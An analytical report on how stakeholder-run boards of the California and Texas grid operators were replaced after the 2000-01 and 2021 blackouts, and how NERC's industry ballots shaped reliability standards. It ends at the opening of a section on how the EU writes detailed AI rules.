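Until 2001 in California and 2021 in Texas, companies that used the grid held seats on the grid operator's governing board, not just votes in the committees below it. Each state's legislature replaced the operator's board within about seven months of the first blackouts.

| State | Board before the crisis | Law that ended it | New board |
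|---|---|---|---|
| California | 26 seats, with members from eleven stakeholder classes | Act of January 2001 | Five members, all appointed by the governor |
| Texas | 16 seats: five independents, six elected by industry, three for consumers, the chief executive and the state regulator's chair (no vote) | Senate Bill 2, June 2021 | 11 seats: eight filled by a committee that three state leaders appoint, and three held by officials |

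### A board that passed FERC's test

California created its grid operator, CAISO, in a 1996 law that opened the state's power supply to competition. Judge Sentelle (2004), in *California Independent System Operator Corporation v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, recounts that the law called for a board of California residents representing eleven classes of stakeholder, including transmission owners, municipal utilities, sellers and end users. Members voted as individuals.

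FERC struck out the residency rule but otherwise accepted the board, because no class could block a decision and no two classes could force one through. Order 2000 later recommended the same test. No industry group came close to a majority. *California PUC derides deregulated electricity market* (de Rouffignac, 2000) quotes observers who counted three members from independent power producers or marketers and three from the big utilities.

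Vantage Consulting audited CAISO for FERC and interviewed more than 125 people. In its January 2002 report, the firm found near-universal agreement that the board had worked very well until mid-2000. Members brought expertise from every part of the industry and put their employers' interests aside. When prices soared, many began to vote in the interest of their company or cause, and major changes could not win a majority.

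FERC dated the trouble earlier, describing in an order of 1 November 2000 a board that had struggled with divisive questions for two years. A redesign of the markets for backup power, planned to take nine to twelve months, had come out in pieces over a much longer period. The two accounts are compatible if the board was good at starting a new organization but bad at making decisions that would shift money among its members.

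### Six votes on a price cap

State regulators required California's three large utilities to buy and sell nearly all their power through a separate spot market, the California Power Exchange. CAISO ran a smaller market, designed for about 5 percent of consumption, to balance supply and demand at the last minute. Its price cap limited only what CAISO would pay. FERC allowed the cap because CAISO could not force anyone to sell to it.

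The cap still affected the larger market, because buyers had little reason to pay more at the Power Exchange than CAISO would pay a few hours later. Many left part of their demand unscheduled, and in some hours CAISO had to find about 6,000 megawatts at the last minute. A lower cap held prices down but gave sellers more reason to sell in other states.

On 14 June 2000, in a heat wave, the utility PG&E cut off almost 100,000 customers around San Francisco, according to the California State Auditor's *Energy Deregulation* (2001). Two weeks later the board began voting on the cap, which stood at $750 per megawatt-hour:

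| Date in 2000 | Motion | Yes | No | Abstain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 June | Cut the cap to $250 | 12 | 12 | not reported | Failed |
| 28 June | Cut it to $500 | 16 | 4 | 4 | Passed |
| 6 July | Cut it to $250 | 12 | 9 | 1 | Failed |
| 1 August | Cut it to $250 | 15 | 6 | 2 | Passed |
| September | Keep $250 after 15 October | 19 | 2 | 1 | Passed |
| 26 October | Replace it with a formula giving $100 to $250 | narrow majority | | | Passed, then voided by FERC |

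Oil & Gas Journal's *California ISO reconsiders price cap* (2000) reports the tie on 28 June, and CAISO's *Motion on Price Caps* (2000) records the next vote. One member then called an emergency meeting, saying she had misunderstood the vote and had meant to support a $250 cap.

*California ISO defeats $250 price cap* (de Rouffignac, 2000) reports that 12 members voted for $250 at that meeting and 9 against, but the motion failed because it needed 13 votes. In effect, an abstention or absence counted as a no, unlike at PJM. CAISO's *Board of Governors Price Cap Resolution* (2000) and *Price Cap Resolution 8-1* (2000) show that by 1 August all twelve supporters had voted yes again, joined by two former opponents and a member who had not voted in July. The counting rule therefore delayed the $250 cap by four weeks, from 10 July to 7 August.

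In its August resolution, the board warned that without other reforms, the lower cap it was adopting would immediately make it harder to keep the system reliable and might cause more power cuts. It expected others to make those reforms, and asked regulators and legislators to approve plants faster and let utilities hedge. It also urged generators to offer all their capacity.

CAISO's *Board of Governors Extension of Price Cap Authority (A2)* (2000) records the September vote, and the Los Angeles Times' *Board Sets Lower Price Cap on Backup Power* (2000) reports the October vote. The board passed four of its six motions, so it was not deadlocked over the cap, but it was slow to reach the level that most voting members wanted and even slower to repair the market.

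There is also little sign that power producers controlled the board. California's utility regulator complained in August that some members or their companies profited from high prices. But the board lowered the price cap three times in four months over the objections of producers, who warned that state meddling would drive away companies willing to build plants, according to the Los Angeles Times article *State Gives Aid Against Soaring Electricity Bills*.

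The evidence of outside pressure is stronger. According to de Rouffignac's sources, politicians and utilities pressured board members to lower the cap. One member resigned in early July and wrote a letter urging colleagues to keep CAISO free of manipulation by market participants. Others described pressure from "people that are very powerful", as one put it. Giving every interest a seat on the board did not protect members from pressure by the governor's office or the companies they dealt with.

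### The chief executive goes around the board

FERC's order of 1 November proposed replacing the stakeholder board with seven voting members. The outgoing board would choose six of them from an independent consultant's list, and the chief executive would be the seventh. FERC also froze the cap at $250 for 60 days, which voided the board's October vote.

By then CAISO's managers had begun to act without the board. In October they sent FERC a plan to limit prices without first putting it to the board. The chief executive, Terry Winter, said the board could not agree because everyone had a different concern or a different idea for changing the market.

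In December supplies ran so short that CAISO declared its first Stage 3 emergency, the last step before rotating blackouts. Its spending on last-minute power rose from about $5 million a day early in the month to $81 million on 7 December, according to CAISO's *California ISO Files Emergency Action with FERC* (2000). The next day Winter asked FERC to replace the hard cap with a "soft cap", which would let sellers bid above $250 if they could document their costs, though they might have to refund the excess. FERC approved the change that day.

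Winter told neither the governor nor the board, although he sat on the board and had voted for the $250 cap in July and August. He later testified to state senators that he had expected "a big, resounding no" followed by three weeks of discussion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electricity Grid Chief Defends His Secretive Action*. CAISO's lawyers maintained that he had the authority to file alone.

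The filing was the operator's fastest decision of the crisis, and the operator made it by keeping it from the board. Its effect is disputed. A spokesman for Governor Gray Davis compared it to throwing gasoline on a fire, saying it led to higher prices that pushed utilities toward bankruptcy. Winter replied that prices began to fall three days later, along with the price of natural gas.

### Two governments, one board

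When FERC issued its *Order Directing Remedies for California Wholesale Electric Markets* on 15 December 2000, it reported apparently unanimous support for replacing the existing board. The dispute was over who would choose the next one. The governor had conceded that there was conflict on the boards but insisted that fixing it was California's job, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *California Gov. Gray inveighs against FERC order*. The state wanted him to appoint every member. FERC refused, but was willing to give the state a part in the process if the new members were independent, for example by letting it choose from a consultant's list of candidates.

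The order required the board to hand its powers to CAISO's management on 29 January 2001 and to act only as an advisory committee after that. FERC would impose its own selection method if talks with the state failed within 90 days.

California's legislature acted first, passing a law in mid-January that created a five-member board appointed by the governor. The attorney general warned the old members that they faced substantial fines if they did not resign within three days, and they resigned.

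That month the state's Department of Water Resources also began buying power, because sellers no longer trusted the credit of the two largest utilities. The department, part of the governor's administration, soon became a major buyer in the markets run by CAISO, whose board the governor now appointed.

Vantage found it hard to criticize the state for stepping in when prices were soaring and blackouts threatened. It also thought the new members took the job seriously, though they had no experience in the industry. But apart from state agencies, none of the parties it interviewed believed CAISO could be independent under this arrangement. The formal process for stakeholder input had disappeared, and the committees that CAISO's tariff required did not exist. Citing the audit, FERC (2002) ordered CAISO on 17 July to replace the governor's board with one chosen by FERC's method.

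### What the court decided in 2004

CAISO and two state agencies sued, and on 22 June 2004 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that FERC had no power to replace the board.

FERC had relied on Section 206, which covers any "practice" that affects a rate, and argued that the method of choosing a board was such a practice. Sentelle, writing for the court, rejected this argument. The surrounding words in the statute concern rates and terms of service, so he read "practice" to cover only things that directly affect a rate or are closely related to it. He also noted that another section gives FERC a narrow power over directors' conflicts of interest, which would be pointless if Section 206 already covered boards. Finally, the same law governs every utility under FERC, so the agency's reading would have let it replace the directors of an ordinary company such as Duke Energy.

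The court left FERC one strong remedy, to stop recognizing CAISO as an independent system operator, but FERC's lawyer had told the judges that the Commission considered this too drastic. In 2005, CAISO proposed a new way of choosing its board, with a professional search firm and a role for stakeholders. In its order on that proposal, FERC said it did not read the 2004 ruling as preventing it from withholding certain permissions.

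Under the ruling, FERC probably could not use Section 206 to install a new PJM board today. It has a better argument for changing the members' veto, because filing rules affect rates more directly than the choice of directors does. The Supreme Court adopted the same "directly affect" test in 2016, in a case about payments for reducing electricity use.

California could remove CAISO's board in days because state law had created the operator. FERC tried for more than three years to seat a board of its own there and failed. No single legislature could remove PJM's board, because PJM operates across several states.

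### What the California board caused

The board's indecision delayed the redesign of the backup power markets and of the system for rationing crowded transmission lines, and it left managers to write emergency proposals by themselves. But FERC concluded that the transmission problem, one of the clearest examples of the board's delay, was not a significant source of that summer's high prices.

The main causes of California's crisis were outside the board's control. The State Auditor ranked market design first among them. State regulators had required the utilities to trade in short-term markets and limited their use of long-term contracts, which encouraged buyers and sellers to misstate how much power they would need or supply in order to move the price. The board could not change those requirements or lift the retail price freeze that kept two of the utilities from passing on their costs.

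Supply was also short. FERC's staff found that over five years demand in California had grown by 5,522 megawatts and generating resources by only 672. Western hydropower output in June 2000 was 23 percent lower than a year earlier. The price of natural gas tripled between January and September, and the price of permits to emit nitrogen oxides, which gas plants needed, rose eightfold.

Some sellers probably made the shortage worse. CAISO's market surveillance committee estimated that power prices in June 2000 were 64.6 percent above a competitive level. In 2003 FERC's staff concluded that Enron and many other companies had manipulated the western markets.

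Regulators and utilities also made poor choices. Market monitors had warned FERC and the state's utility regulator of design flaws since 1998, and according to the auditor neither agency fully addressed them. In March 2000 the state regulator allowed the utilities to sign more long-term contracts, but they signed fewer than they could have. Those they signed saved about $706 million between May and September. FERC admitted in its December order that it had deferred to California on every significant part of the market's design.

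A better board might have fixed some of CAISO's own rules sooner and warned other bodies more forcefully, but it could not have built plants, filled reservoirs or let the utilities sign contracts. Responsibility was so divided that each body could blame another. The legislature had set the retail rates, the state regulator had restricted the utilities' buying, FERC had approved the market, and the board ran part of it.

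### Texas, February 2021

Most of Texas is on a grid with few links to neighboring grids, so FERC does not regulate its wholesale market. The grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), answers to the state's Public Utility Commission, whose members the governor appoints. Vantage noted in 2002 that Texas law had at first required a board made up entirely of stakeholders.

By 2021, generators, power marketers, retailers, investor-owned utilities, municipal utilities and cooperatives each elected one member of the Texas board. Industrial, commercial and residential customers each had one representative, and a state official represented residential customers. Five members had no ties to any of these groups.

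In the early hours of 15 February 2021, during Winter Storm Uri, power plants failed faster than ERCOT could replace their output. ERCOT ordered utilities to cut customers' power, eventually by about 20,000 megawatts. The storm left millions of people without power, some for a week or more, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2021). The state later counted 246 deaths.

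The most expensive decision of the week was the Public Utility Commission's order on 15 February to correct the wholesale price of electricity. ERCOT's software had treated customers who had been cut off as if they did not want power, so the price had fallen well below its cap in the middle of the shortage. The order put the price at the cap of $9,000 per megawatt-hour, which was supposed to bring every available plant online and keep large users off the system.

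ERCOT stopped ordering outages just before midnight on 17 February but kept the price at $9,000 until the morning of 19 February. Potomac Economics, which monitors the Texas market, estimated that keeping the price there for those 33 hours added about $16 billion in charges. The commission refused to recalculate the prices, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld its orders in 2024. People Newspapers reported that the state also approved a plan to cover companies' losses by adding charges to most Texans' bills, probably for two decades.

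The board was the first to lose members, although it had neither issued the price order nor refused to revise it. On 23 February, five members, all living outside Texas, announced that they were leaving. Four of them, including the chair and vice chair, were independent members. The remaining members dismissed ERCOT's chief executive in early March, and by mid-March all three utility commissioners had resigned or announced that they would.

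### Senate Bill 2

The bill to replace the board passed the Senate by 30 votes to 1 in April and a House committee by 13 to 0, according to the House Research Organization's *Revising selection process for ERCOT board, requiring Texas residency* (2021). Wind and solar trade groups were among those who testified against it. The law took effect on 8 June, 113 days after the blackouts began.

The Texas Legislature's *TX SB2* removed the rule that "appropriate stakeholders elect members". The governor, the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House each name one person to a selection committee. With help from an outside consulting firm, the committee picks eight of ERCOT's board members and chooses the chair and vice chair from among them. The other three seats go to ERCOT's chief executive, the head of the utility commission and the state official who represents small consumers. The commission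 must also approve ERCOT's bylaws.

Every member of ERCOT's new board must live in Texas. A third of the old board did not, KENS 5 reported. The rule was a response to public anger at out-of-state board members, most of whom were independents, whom a reformer would want to keep. FERC had rejected a residency rule in California in 1996 because it was discriminatory, but it had no authority over ERCOT's board.

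The board's industry seats explain little of what happened in February. A joint inquiry by FERC and NERC attributed about three-quarters of the plant failures to frozen equipment or problems with fuel, mostly natural gas. ERCOT's board owned no plants or pipelines. The legislature and the commission were mainly responsible for deciding whether Texas plants had to prepare for cold, and they had left it largely to the companies after a similar storm in 2011. A second bill, signed on the same day as Senate Bill 2, required some suppliers to protect their equipment from cold, and national winter reliability standards came separately.

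Generators on the board may plausibly have made it less eager to press for costly winter protection, but without an example of a vote or proposal they blocked, this is a guess. The legislature's case for changing the board was partly about control, as the bill's sponsor wanted to give "state leadership more influence" over ERCOT, in the words of the Senate Research Center.

### Later emergencies

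California's crisis eased within months of the change of board. By late September 2001 the spot price was about $30 per megawatt-hour, and the state had gone through the summer without another rolling blackout, according to Weisenmiller, McClary and colleagues (2001), in *California*. Little of this was due to the governor's board, because by then FERC had capped prices across the West, the state was buying power for the utilities, and available generation comfortably exceeded peak demand.

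On 14 and 15 August 2020, during a heat wave, CAISO ordered the first rotating outages since 2001. CAISO and two state agencies blamed extreme heat, planning targets that had not kept up with the loss of solar power in the evening, and some practices in CAISO's own day-ahead market. An independent expert board might have caught the problems with the market practices, but the state agencies shared responsibility for the planning targets. In September 2022 demand reached a new record, and CAISO avoided rotating outages. In findings attached to a 2023 bill, the California Legislature credited cooperation across the western states.

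Texas has a better record under its new board. ERCOT got through severe cold spells in December 2022 and January 2024 without ordering outages. It also avoided outages in September 2023, when it declared its first high-level emergency since Winter Storm Uri on a hot evening with little wind. But the improvement cannot be traced to the new board members, because by then Texas also had winter rules for power plants and far more solar power and batteries than in 2021, and neither cold spell was as severe as Uri.

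### What political control cost

Both states took seats away from market participants and gave politicians the power to fill them. CAISO's lines are part of a grid that covers the West, and FERC had wanted a CAISO board that would consider the whole region. After the change, other states had little reason to put their lines under a board chosen by California's governor. Vantage noted in 2002 that the new board was not dealing with regional plans, and the 2016 plan for a multistate board stalled.

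The 2023 bill stated that the legislature wanted CAISO to become a regional operator with "fully independent governance". *California § 337* (2025), part of the Public Utilities Code, still provides for a five-member board, but the legislature has set conditions under which an independent regional organization could govern CAISO's markets. This was the first step toward undoing an arrangement made in a few days during the crisis 24 years earlier.

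In Texas the drawback is harder to see, because ERCOT has no neighboring states to deter. The risk is that the same few officials have influence over both the operator and its regulator. The governor appoints the commission that set the $9,000 price, and now also helps choose the board that would have to object to such an order. Until 2021, the board included members elected by retailers and municipal utilities, which had to buy power at that price, though there is no sign that these members stopped or shortened the order.

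FERC's 2000 plan for California was meant to avoid both kinds of dependence. A consultant would have drawn up a list of candidates, and the outgoing stakeholder board would have chosen the new board from it and then disbanded. Texas also used a consultant, but let a committee named by politicians make the choice. Neither state tried FERC's plan, so there is no record of how a board chosen that way would have handled the next emergency.

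## Industry ballots on power grid reliability standards

NERC is the closest thing in electricity to a safety standards body. It writes the technical rules that keep the grid from collapsing, covering reserves, equipment settings, cold weather and other subjects, but it does not run power lines or markets. The companies that have to follow the rules vote on them first. The rules apply in Texas too, although FERC does not regulate the wholesale market there.

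### From voluntary policies to federal law

Utilities founded NERC in 1968, three years after a blackout across the Northeast. For almost four decades its operating policies were voluntary, and NERC could not penalize a company that ignored them.

On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees, and a failed alarm system kept the local utility's operators from noticing in time. The failures spread, and more than 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, according to NERC's *Board Invokes Special Standards Authority for First Time* (2024). Investigators from the two governments found that companies had violated several of NERC's policies, and their first recommendation was to make reliability standards mandatory. Congress had been considering bills to do that since the late 1990s and passed one as part of the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added Section 215 to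 the Federal Power Act.

FERC certified NERC under that section in 2006, and the first 83 standards became enforceable in June 2007. A company that broke one could face a fine of up to $1 million a day for each violation, a limit that has since risen with inflation. Electricity users pay for NERC through charges that FERC approves each year.

FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) lists the Commission's powers under Section 215. FERC can approve a standard that NERC proposes or send it back, and it can order NERC to submit a standard on a specific matter and set a deadline. It cannot write or edit a standard itself. When FERC objects to part of a proposal, it often approves the whole so that some rule is in force, and orders NERC to fix that part.

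Section 215 requires openness, due process and a balance of interests in drafting standards, but not a vote. NERC's ballot comes from its own rules and its past as a voluntary association, much as PJM's votes came from the choices of its founding utilities.

### How a draft becomes a standard

1. Anyone can propose a project. The Standards Committee, which the voting members elect, decides whether to start it.
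2. A drafting team, made up mostly of engineers from the affected companies, writes a draft.
3. NERC posts the draft for public comment, normally for 45 days. Companies that want to vote join a ballot pool for that standard.
4. The pool votes near the end of the comment period. Three-quarters of its members must take part, and the draft needs two-thirds of the weighted vote.
5. If the draft fails, the team revises it and holds another ballot. If it passes, the pool holds a final ballot, in which earlier votes carry over unless members change them.
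6. NERC's independent Board of Trustees adopts the standard, and NERC asks FERC to approve it.

Voters fall into ten segments, and each company and its affiliates together get one vote per segment (NERC, 2026). This rule prevents the kind of affiliate voting found in PJM's lower committees. But a utility that owns lines and power plants, serves customers and trades power can still vote in four segments.

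NERC's *CIP-014-3 Ballot Result Summary* gives full figures for one ballot, on a revision of the standard for physical security at substations:

| Segment | Pool | Yes | No | Weight | Weighted yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 99 | 43 | 31 | 1.0 | 0.581 |
| Regional grid operators | 8 | 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.500 |
| Companies serving retail customers | 77 | 36 | 23 | 1.0 | 0.610 |
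| Utilities dependent on others' lines | 17 | 6 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.545 |
| Generators | 74 | 29 | 26 | 1.0 | 0.527 |
| Brokers and marketers | 51 | 22 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.524 |
| Large end users | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small end users | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| Government bodies | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| Regional reliability bodies | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.400 |
| Total | 337 | 147 | 108 | 6.4 | 3.888 |

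Another 26 members abstained, and two voted no without giving a reason. These 28 counted toward the quorum but not toward the result. Turnout was therefore 283 of 337, or 84 percent, well above the quorum.

A segment has a weight of 1 if at least ten of its votes count toward the result. Otherwise it gets 0.1 for each such vote, so that one or two voters cannot speak for a whole segment. The weighted yes in each row is the weight times the share of yes votes, and the result is

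3.888 / 6.4 = 60.75 percent

The ballot failed because it fell short of the required 66.67 percent. If the five dependent utilities that voted no had voted yes, the result would have been 67.9 percent. Among transmission owners, 29 of the 31 opponents would have had to switch to get the same outcome.

Two full segments voting unanimously against a draft cannot block it in this ballot, because the other segments could still supply 68.75 percent, which is enough to pass. At PJM, two sectors can block a proposal. The harder problem is that end users were mostly missing. Only one end user's vote counted, with 1.6 percent of the total weight, while end-use customers hold a fifth of the vote at PJM. Five industry segments held 78 percent of the weight in this ballot.

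### When a ballot fails

A failed ballot normally leaves the old rule in place, or no rule at all. This is a legal problem when FERC has ordered NERC to submit a standard, because voters could in effect veto a federal order. In 2010, after voters rejected a draft that responded to a FERC directive, FERC told NERC to fix this problem.

Section 321 of NERC's Rules of Procedure lets the board act when a ballot fails to produce a standard that a regulator has ordered. The board can send the draft back for a technical conference and a quick new ballot. If the new vote falls short of two-thirds but reaches 60 percent, the board can still adopt the standard. Section 321.5 also lets the board adopt a standard without another ballot, after having the Standards Committee prepare a draft and posting it for 45 days of public comment.

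NERC has announced two uses of the rule, in August 2024 for solar, wind and battery equipment and in January 2025 for winter readiness. RTO Insider's *Section 321*, a running list of the outlet's coverage, shows no further use up to the end of January 2026.

### Physical security, 2014

In April 2013 attackers fired rifles at a substation near San Jose, California, and damaged 17 transformers. On 7 March 2014 FERC gave NERC 90 days to submit a standard on physical attacks. NERC shortened the comment and voting periods, and the draft passed on the first ballot. NERC filed it on 23 May, 77 days after the order, and FERC approved it that November.

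The standard was easy for owners to accept. It requires them to identify the substations whose loss could destabilize the grid, have an outside party check the list, and write a security plan for each site. It does not prescribe walls, cameras or any other specific measure. The draft covered substations whose loss could cause "widespread instability", but FERC had NERC delete "widespread" because the draft did not define the word and owners might have used it to shorten their lists.

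Later changes have been much slower than the original standard, which took 77 days under a federal deadline. NERC began a project in 2023 to tighten how owners choose the substations, and it filed the revised standard about three years later, on 16 July 2026, according to *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), a presentation by Texas RE, the regional body that enforces NERC's standards in Texas.

### Winter readiness, 2011 to 2025

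In February 2011 a freeze disabled power plants in Texas and the Southwest, and grid operators cut off millions of customers. FERC and NERC staff investigated and recommended that plant owners prepare better for cold. NERC responded with a voluntary guideline. After another cold-weather emergency in January 2018, the staff recommended a mandatory standard. NERC was still working on it when blackouts hit Texas in February 2021. The first winter requirements took effect in April 2023, twelve years after the 2011 freeze.

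Those requirements were mostly about plans and training. A stricter standard, EOP-012, was supposed to make sure that plants could run in extreme cold. FERC approved the first version in February 2023 but ordered several changes. One concerned exemptions, which owners could claim for vaguely defined technical, commercial or operational reasons.

Voters rejected the second version of the standard on its first ballot, with more than 56 percent of the weighted vote against it, according to RTO Insider's *Industry Cool on Revised Winter Weather Standard*. In late 2023 the board's chair, Ken DeFontes, said the board would have "no other choice" but to use the special rule if a further ballot in January failed, Utility Dive reported. Voters approved a draft early in 2024, so the board did not need to use the rule. FERC approved the standard in June, again with orders to revise it, this time by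 27 March 2025.

The third version did even worse. Its last ballot reached 44.54 percent approval, only two points more than the one before, so the board invoked Section 321.5 in January 2025 (NERC, 2025). The board then voted to send the new standard to FERC without ballot approval, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Board Approves Cold Weather Standard*. The standard took effect on 1 October 2025.

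### Solar, wind and battery equipment, 2016 to 2026

Solar plants, batteries and most modern wind turbines feed the grid through inverters, electronic devices that convert their output to alternating current. A short circuit on a power line makes the voltage dip for a fraction of a second. Many inverters switched off when this happened, so a minor fault that older plants would have kept running through could remove a large amount of supply. In August 2016 a wildfire in California caused faults on nearby lines, and about 1,200 megawatts of solar power disconnected from the grid. Similar events followed in Texas in 2021 and 2022.

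On 19 October 2023, FERC's Order 901 directed NERC to write standards for inverter-based resources in stages, due by 4 November in 2024, 2025 and 2026. PRC-029-1, due in 2024, requires inverters to stay connected through short disturbances, known as ride-through. It failed several ballots, which NERC said had put the deadline in doubt. In August 2024, NERC's board invoked Section 321 for the first time.

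A revised draft passed its industry ballot that autumn, RTO Insider reported, so the board never had to adopt a standard that voters had rejected. FERC proposed to approve the standard that December, in *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2024). It approved the standard on 24 July 2025, according to the *NERC Standards Balloting Summary* (2026) kept by New York's reliability council, NYSRC.

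The standard came into force on 1 October 2026, but some owners could not comply in time. Too few manufacturers and vendors were available to do the design work, so NERC told its enforcement staff they could use discretion, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026). Owners of existing plants whose hardware cannot meet the rules have until October 2027 to apply for an exemption. Voters had already approved a revision in July 2026, with 88.12 percent in favor.

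### Data centers, 2024 to 2026

Data centers protect their servers from voltage dips by switching to on-site batteries or generators. In July 2024, a fault in northern Virginia caused data centers drawing about 1,500 megawatts to do this at once. Losing that much demand suddenly can be as disruptive as losing supply, because power plants keep producing power for customers who have stopped drawing it.

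NERC formed a task force that October and issued an alert to the industry in September 2025, according to *NERC Large Load Actions* (Lauby, 2026). Companies' responses to the alert persuaded NERC to move faster. It opened a standards project on 18 March 2026 and planned to file by the end of the year. FERC agreed with NERC's plans but wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines", so on 16 July it made that date binding. It also asked for a plan by 1 March 2027 for a second phase of standards.

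A mass disconnection of data centers in northern Virginia six days after the order prompted PJM to consider its own rules. It was the largest such event in PJM's history, according to *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026).

The initial ballot closed on 18 September, after a comment period of 30 days instead of the usual 45. The standards had passed their final ballot by 15 October (Patel 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). That left at most 27 days, too little time for a failed round and a serious rewrite. NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

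The three new standards cover the information data centers must give grid planners, their communications with grid operators, and the coordination of protective equipment. FERC had asked only for "essential actions" in the first phase. PJM's separate proposal, also filed in November, deals more directly with keeping data centers connected during a disturbance.

NERC's board can also act without a ballot. Under Section 800 of the Rules of Procedure, it can approve an alert that lists essential actions, a power it used for data centers in a board resolution (NERC 2026). Companies must report what they have done in response to such an alert, but NERC cannot fine them for declining to take the actions.

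### Where the time went

| | Physical security | Winter readiness | Solar, wind and batteries | Data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First major event | April 2013 | February 2011 | August 2016 | July 2024 |
| First FERC order to write or fix a standard | March 2014 | February 2023 | October 2023 | July 2026 |
| Wait for that order | 11 months | 12 years | 7 years | 2 years |
| Order to filing | 77 days | About 9 months for the third version | About 12 months | About 4 months |
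| Failed ballots | None | At least three | Several | None reported |
| In force | October 2015 | April 2023 (first rules), October 2025 (third version) | October 2026 | Awaiting FERC |

Once FERC had set a deadline, NERC filed within about a year, whether or not ballots failed. Most of the delay came before that. For winter readiness and inverters, NERC relied on guidelines and alerts for years, and FERC did not order a standard during that time, though it could have.

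The winter and inverter drafts failed repeatedly despite deadlines. But the deadlines limited how long voters could block a standard, because NERC had to file something and its board had a way to do so without their approval. The inverter ballot passed about two months after the board invoked the special rule. Some voters probably changed their minds because the alternative was a standard written without them, though the draft had also changed.

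A project without the same pressure has stalled. Its draft on detailed computer modeling of new plants and large customers failed in November 2025 with 32 percent approval, according to NYSRC's *NERC Std Balloting Summary* (2025). Texas RE, which lists the project as medium priority, reported it on hold in August 2026, possibly in part because the data center project was rewriting the same standard.

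Deadlines may not deserve all the credit. FERC tends to order a standard after much of the technical work has been done through years of event reports and guidelines, so the projects with deadlines may have been the ones that were ready. NERC had also chosen December 2026 for the data center standards four months before FERC ordered that date, so the order does not explain the timetable, though it may have helped to win votes.

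### Rewriting the process

In 2023, before it had used the special rule, NERC proposed changes to its Standard Processes Manual to help it respond faster to urgent needs. Voters rejected the first attempt and passed the second by 183 to 7, according to RTO Insider's *NERC's Standards Process Changes Pass on Second Ballot*. The board still had to use the special rule twice in the next two years.

In February 2025, a month after the second use, the board set up an industry-led task force to rethink how NERC starts, drafts and ballots standards. Its July white paper (NERC, 2025) argued that standards had to keep up with how fast risks to the grid appear. Draft recommendations followed in October, and the board accepted the final version in February 2026 after public comment, according to *NERC Standard Modernization Effort Moves to Implementation Phase* from MRO, the regional reliability body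 for the upper Midwest.

The new framework divides the work into three shorter steps and prioritizes projects twice a year. A new subcommittee on standards development will sit under an existing committee on reliability issues. RTO Insider reported in March that NERC had tried out the recommendations on the data center project, so the new process may account for some of that project's speed.

The changes also need the voters' approval. NERC opened the revised manual to comment on 26 August 2026 and held the ballot from 16 to 26 October. Anyone could comment on the accompanying changes to the Rules of Procedure, but only registered voters and the people they named could comment on the manual.

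One objection is about control of the agenda. Shockley, who advises companies on compliance, points out in *Rebuilding the Runway While the Planes Are Still Landing* that the overhaul changes who writes the rules as well as how fast they appear, and that few companies pay attention to this. Members can vote down a draft, but they cannot vote on a project that a priority list leaves out. PJM's members have a similar complaint about issue charges.

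Speed can also reduce quality. The inverter standard reached FERC on time, but NERC then had to ease enforcement because vendors could not do the work. It also had to hold a vote on a revision before the original took effect. A longer process might have caught the vendor problem, but the industry had already had several chances to raise it in earlier ballots, and the standard was already late relative to the events that prompted it.

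An industry-led group designed the overhaul, so the overhaul was unlikely to take the vote away from industry, and the data center trial kept the ballot. Faster drafting does not help much if more than half the weighted vote is against the substance, as it was with the winter standard.

### Whether ballots weakened the standards

The winter standard is the best evidence that they did. FERC twice found the approved text too loose, and voters then rejected the drafts meant to tighten it. Under the version that the board adopted without a ballot, owners must submit the exemptions they claim to the enforcement authority. Exemptions they had already declared were due within 45 days of the effective date. According to Coyne's summary of the compliance dates, some repair deadlines now run from the date the authority validates a claim. This is stricter than letting owners judge their own exemptions.

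But voters sometimes oppose a rule for reasons other than escaping it. NERC publishes the votes without sorting them by motive, and some engineers who opposed the winter drafts may have thought them unworkable. In the inverter case, the later vendor shortage suggests that at least some objections had a basis.

The most visible weakening of the data center rules happened before any vote. In April 2026 NERC proposed to cover sites of 20 megawatts or more connected at 60 kilovolts (Climate Solutions Law, *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments*). In August it raised the size threshold to 50 megawatts (Ampyx Cyber, 2026, *NERC Computational Load Registration*), and the proposed rules now cover only sites of at least that size connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC made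 the change while revising its registration criteria in response to comments, and those criteria go to the board and FERC without an industry ballot. Written comments can therefore narrow a rule just as a vote can. Whether the change matters depends on how much demand comes from sites between 20 and 50 megawatts. The events that worried NERC involved many sites dropping off together, so small ones could add up.

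Ballots may have a larger effect on what drafting teams propose, though nobody can measure it. The teams know that a standard needs two-thirds of the vote, and they may leave out anything that would make it fail. The physical security standard let owners choose their own measures and passed at once. A version that required specific barriers at every critical site would have better tested whether voters would accept an expensive rule, but nobody put one to a ballot.

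Who pays also affects the result. The winter standard put costs on generators, which vote in these ballots. The data center standards put many of their costs on technology companies, which have had little presence in them. The segment for large end users had one member in the physical security ballot described above, who did not vote. If the pool for the data center ballot was similar, utilities and generators were voting mostly on rules for other companies. That would explain the quick approval as well as any deadline does. NERC's second phase, due to begin in 2027, will be a better test if data center operators register to vote in large numbers.

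## How Europe has written its AI rules: a standards committee and a code of practice

The European Union has used two methods to write detailed rules for AI, and neither gave the companies bound by the rules a vote like NERC's. For standards, a committee of experts works by consensus and national standards organizations vote at the end. For the code of practice, a small group of independent chairs consulted about a thousand participants and then decided the final text themselves. The chairs took just over nine months, while the committee's first standard took legal effect more than three years after the request.

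Both sets of rules add detail to the AI Act, a 2024 EU law. The Act sets broad duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

### How the standards committee works

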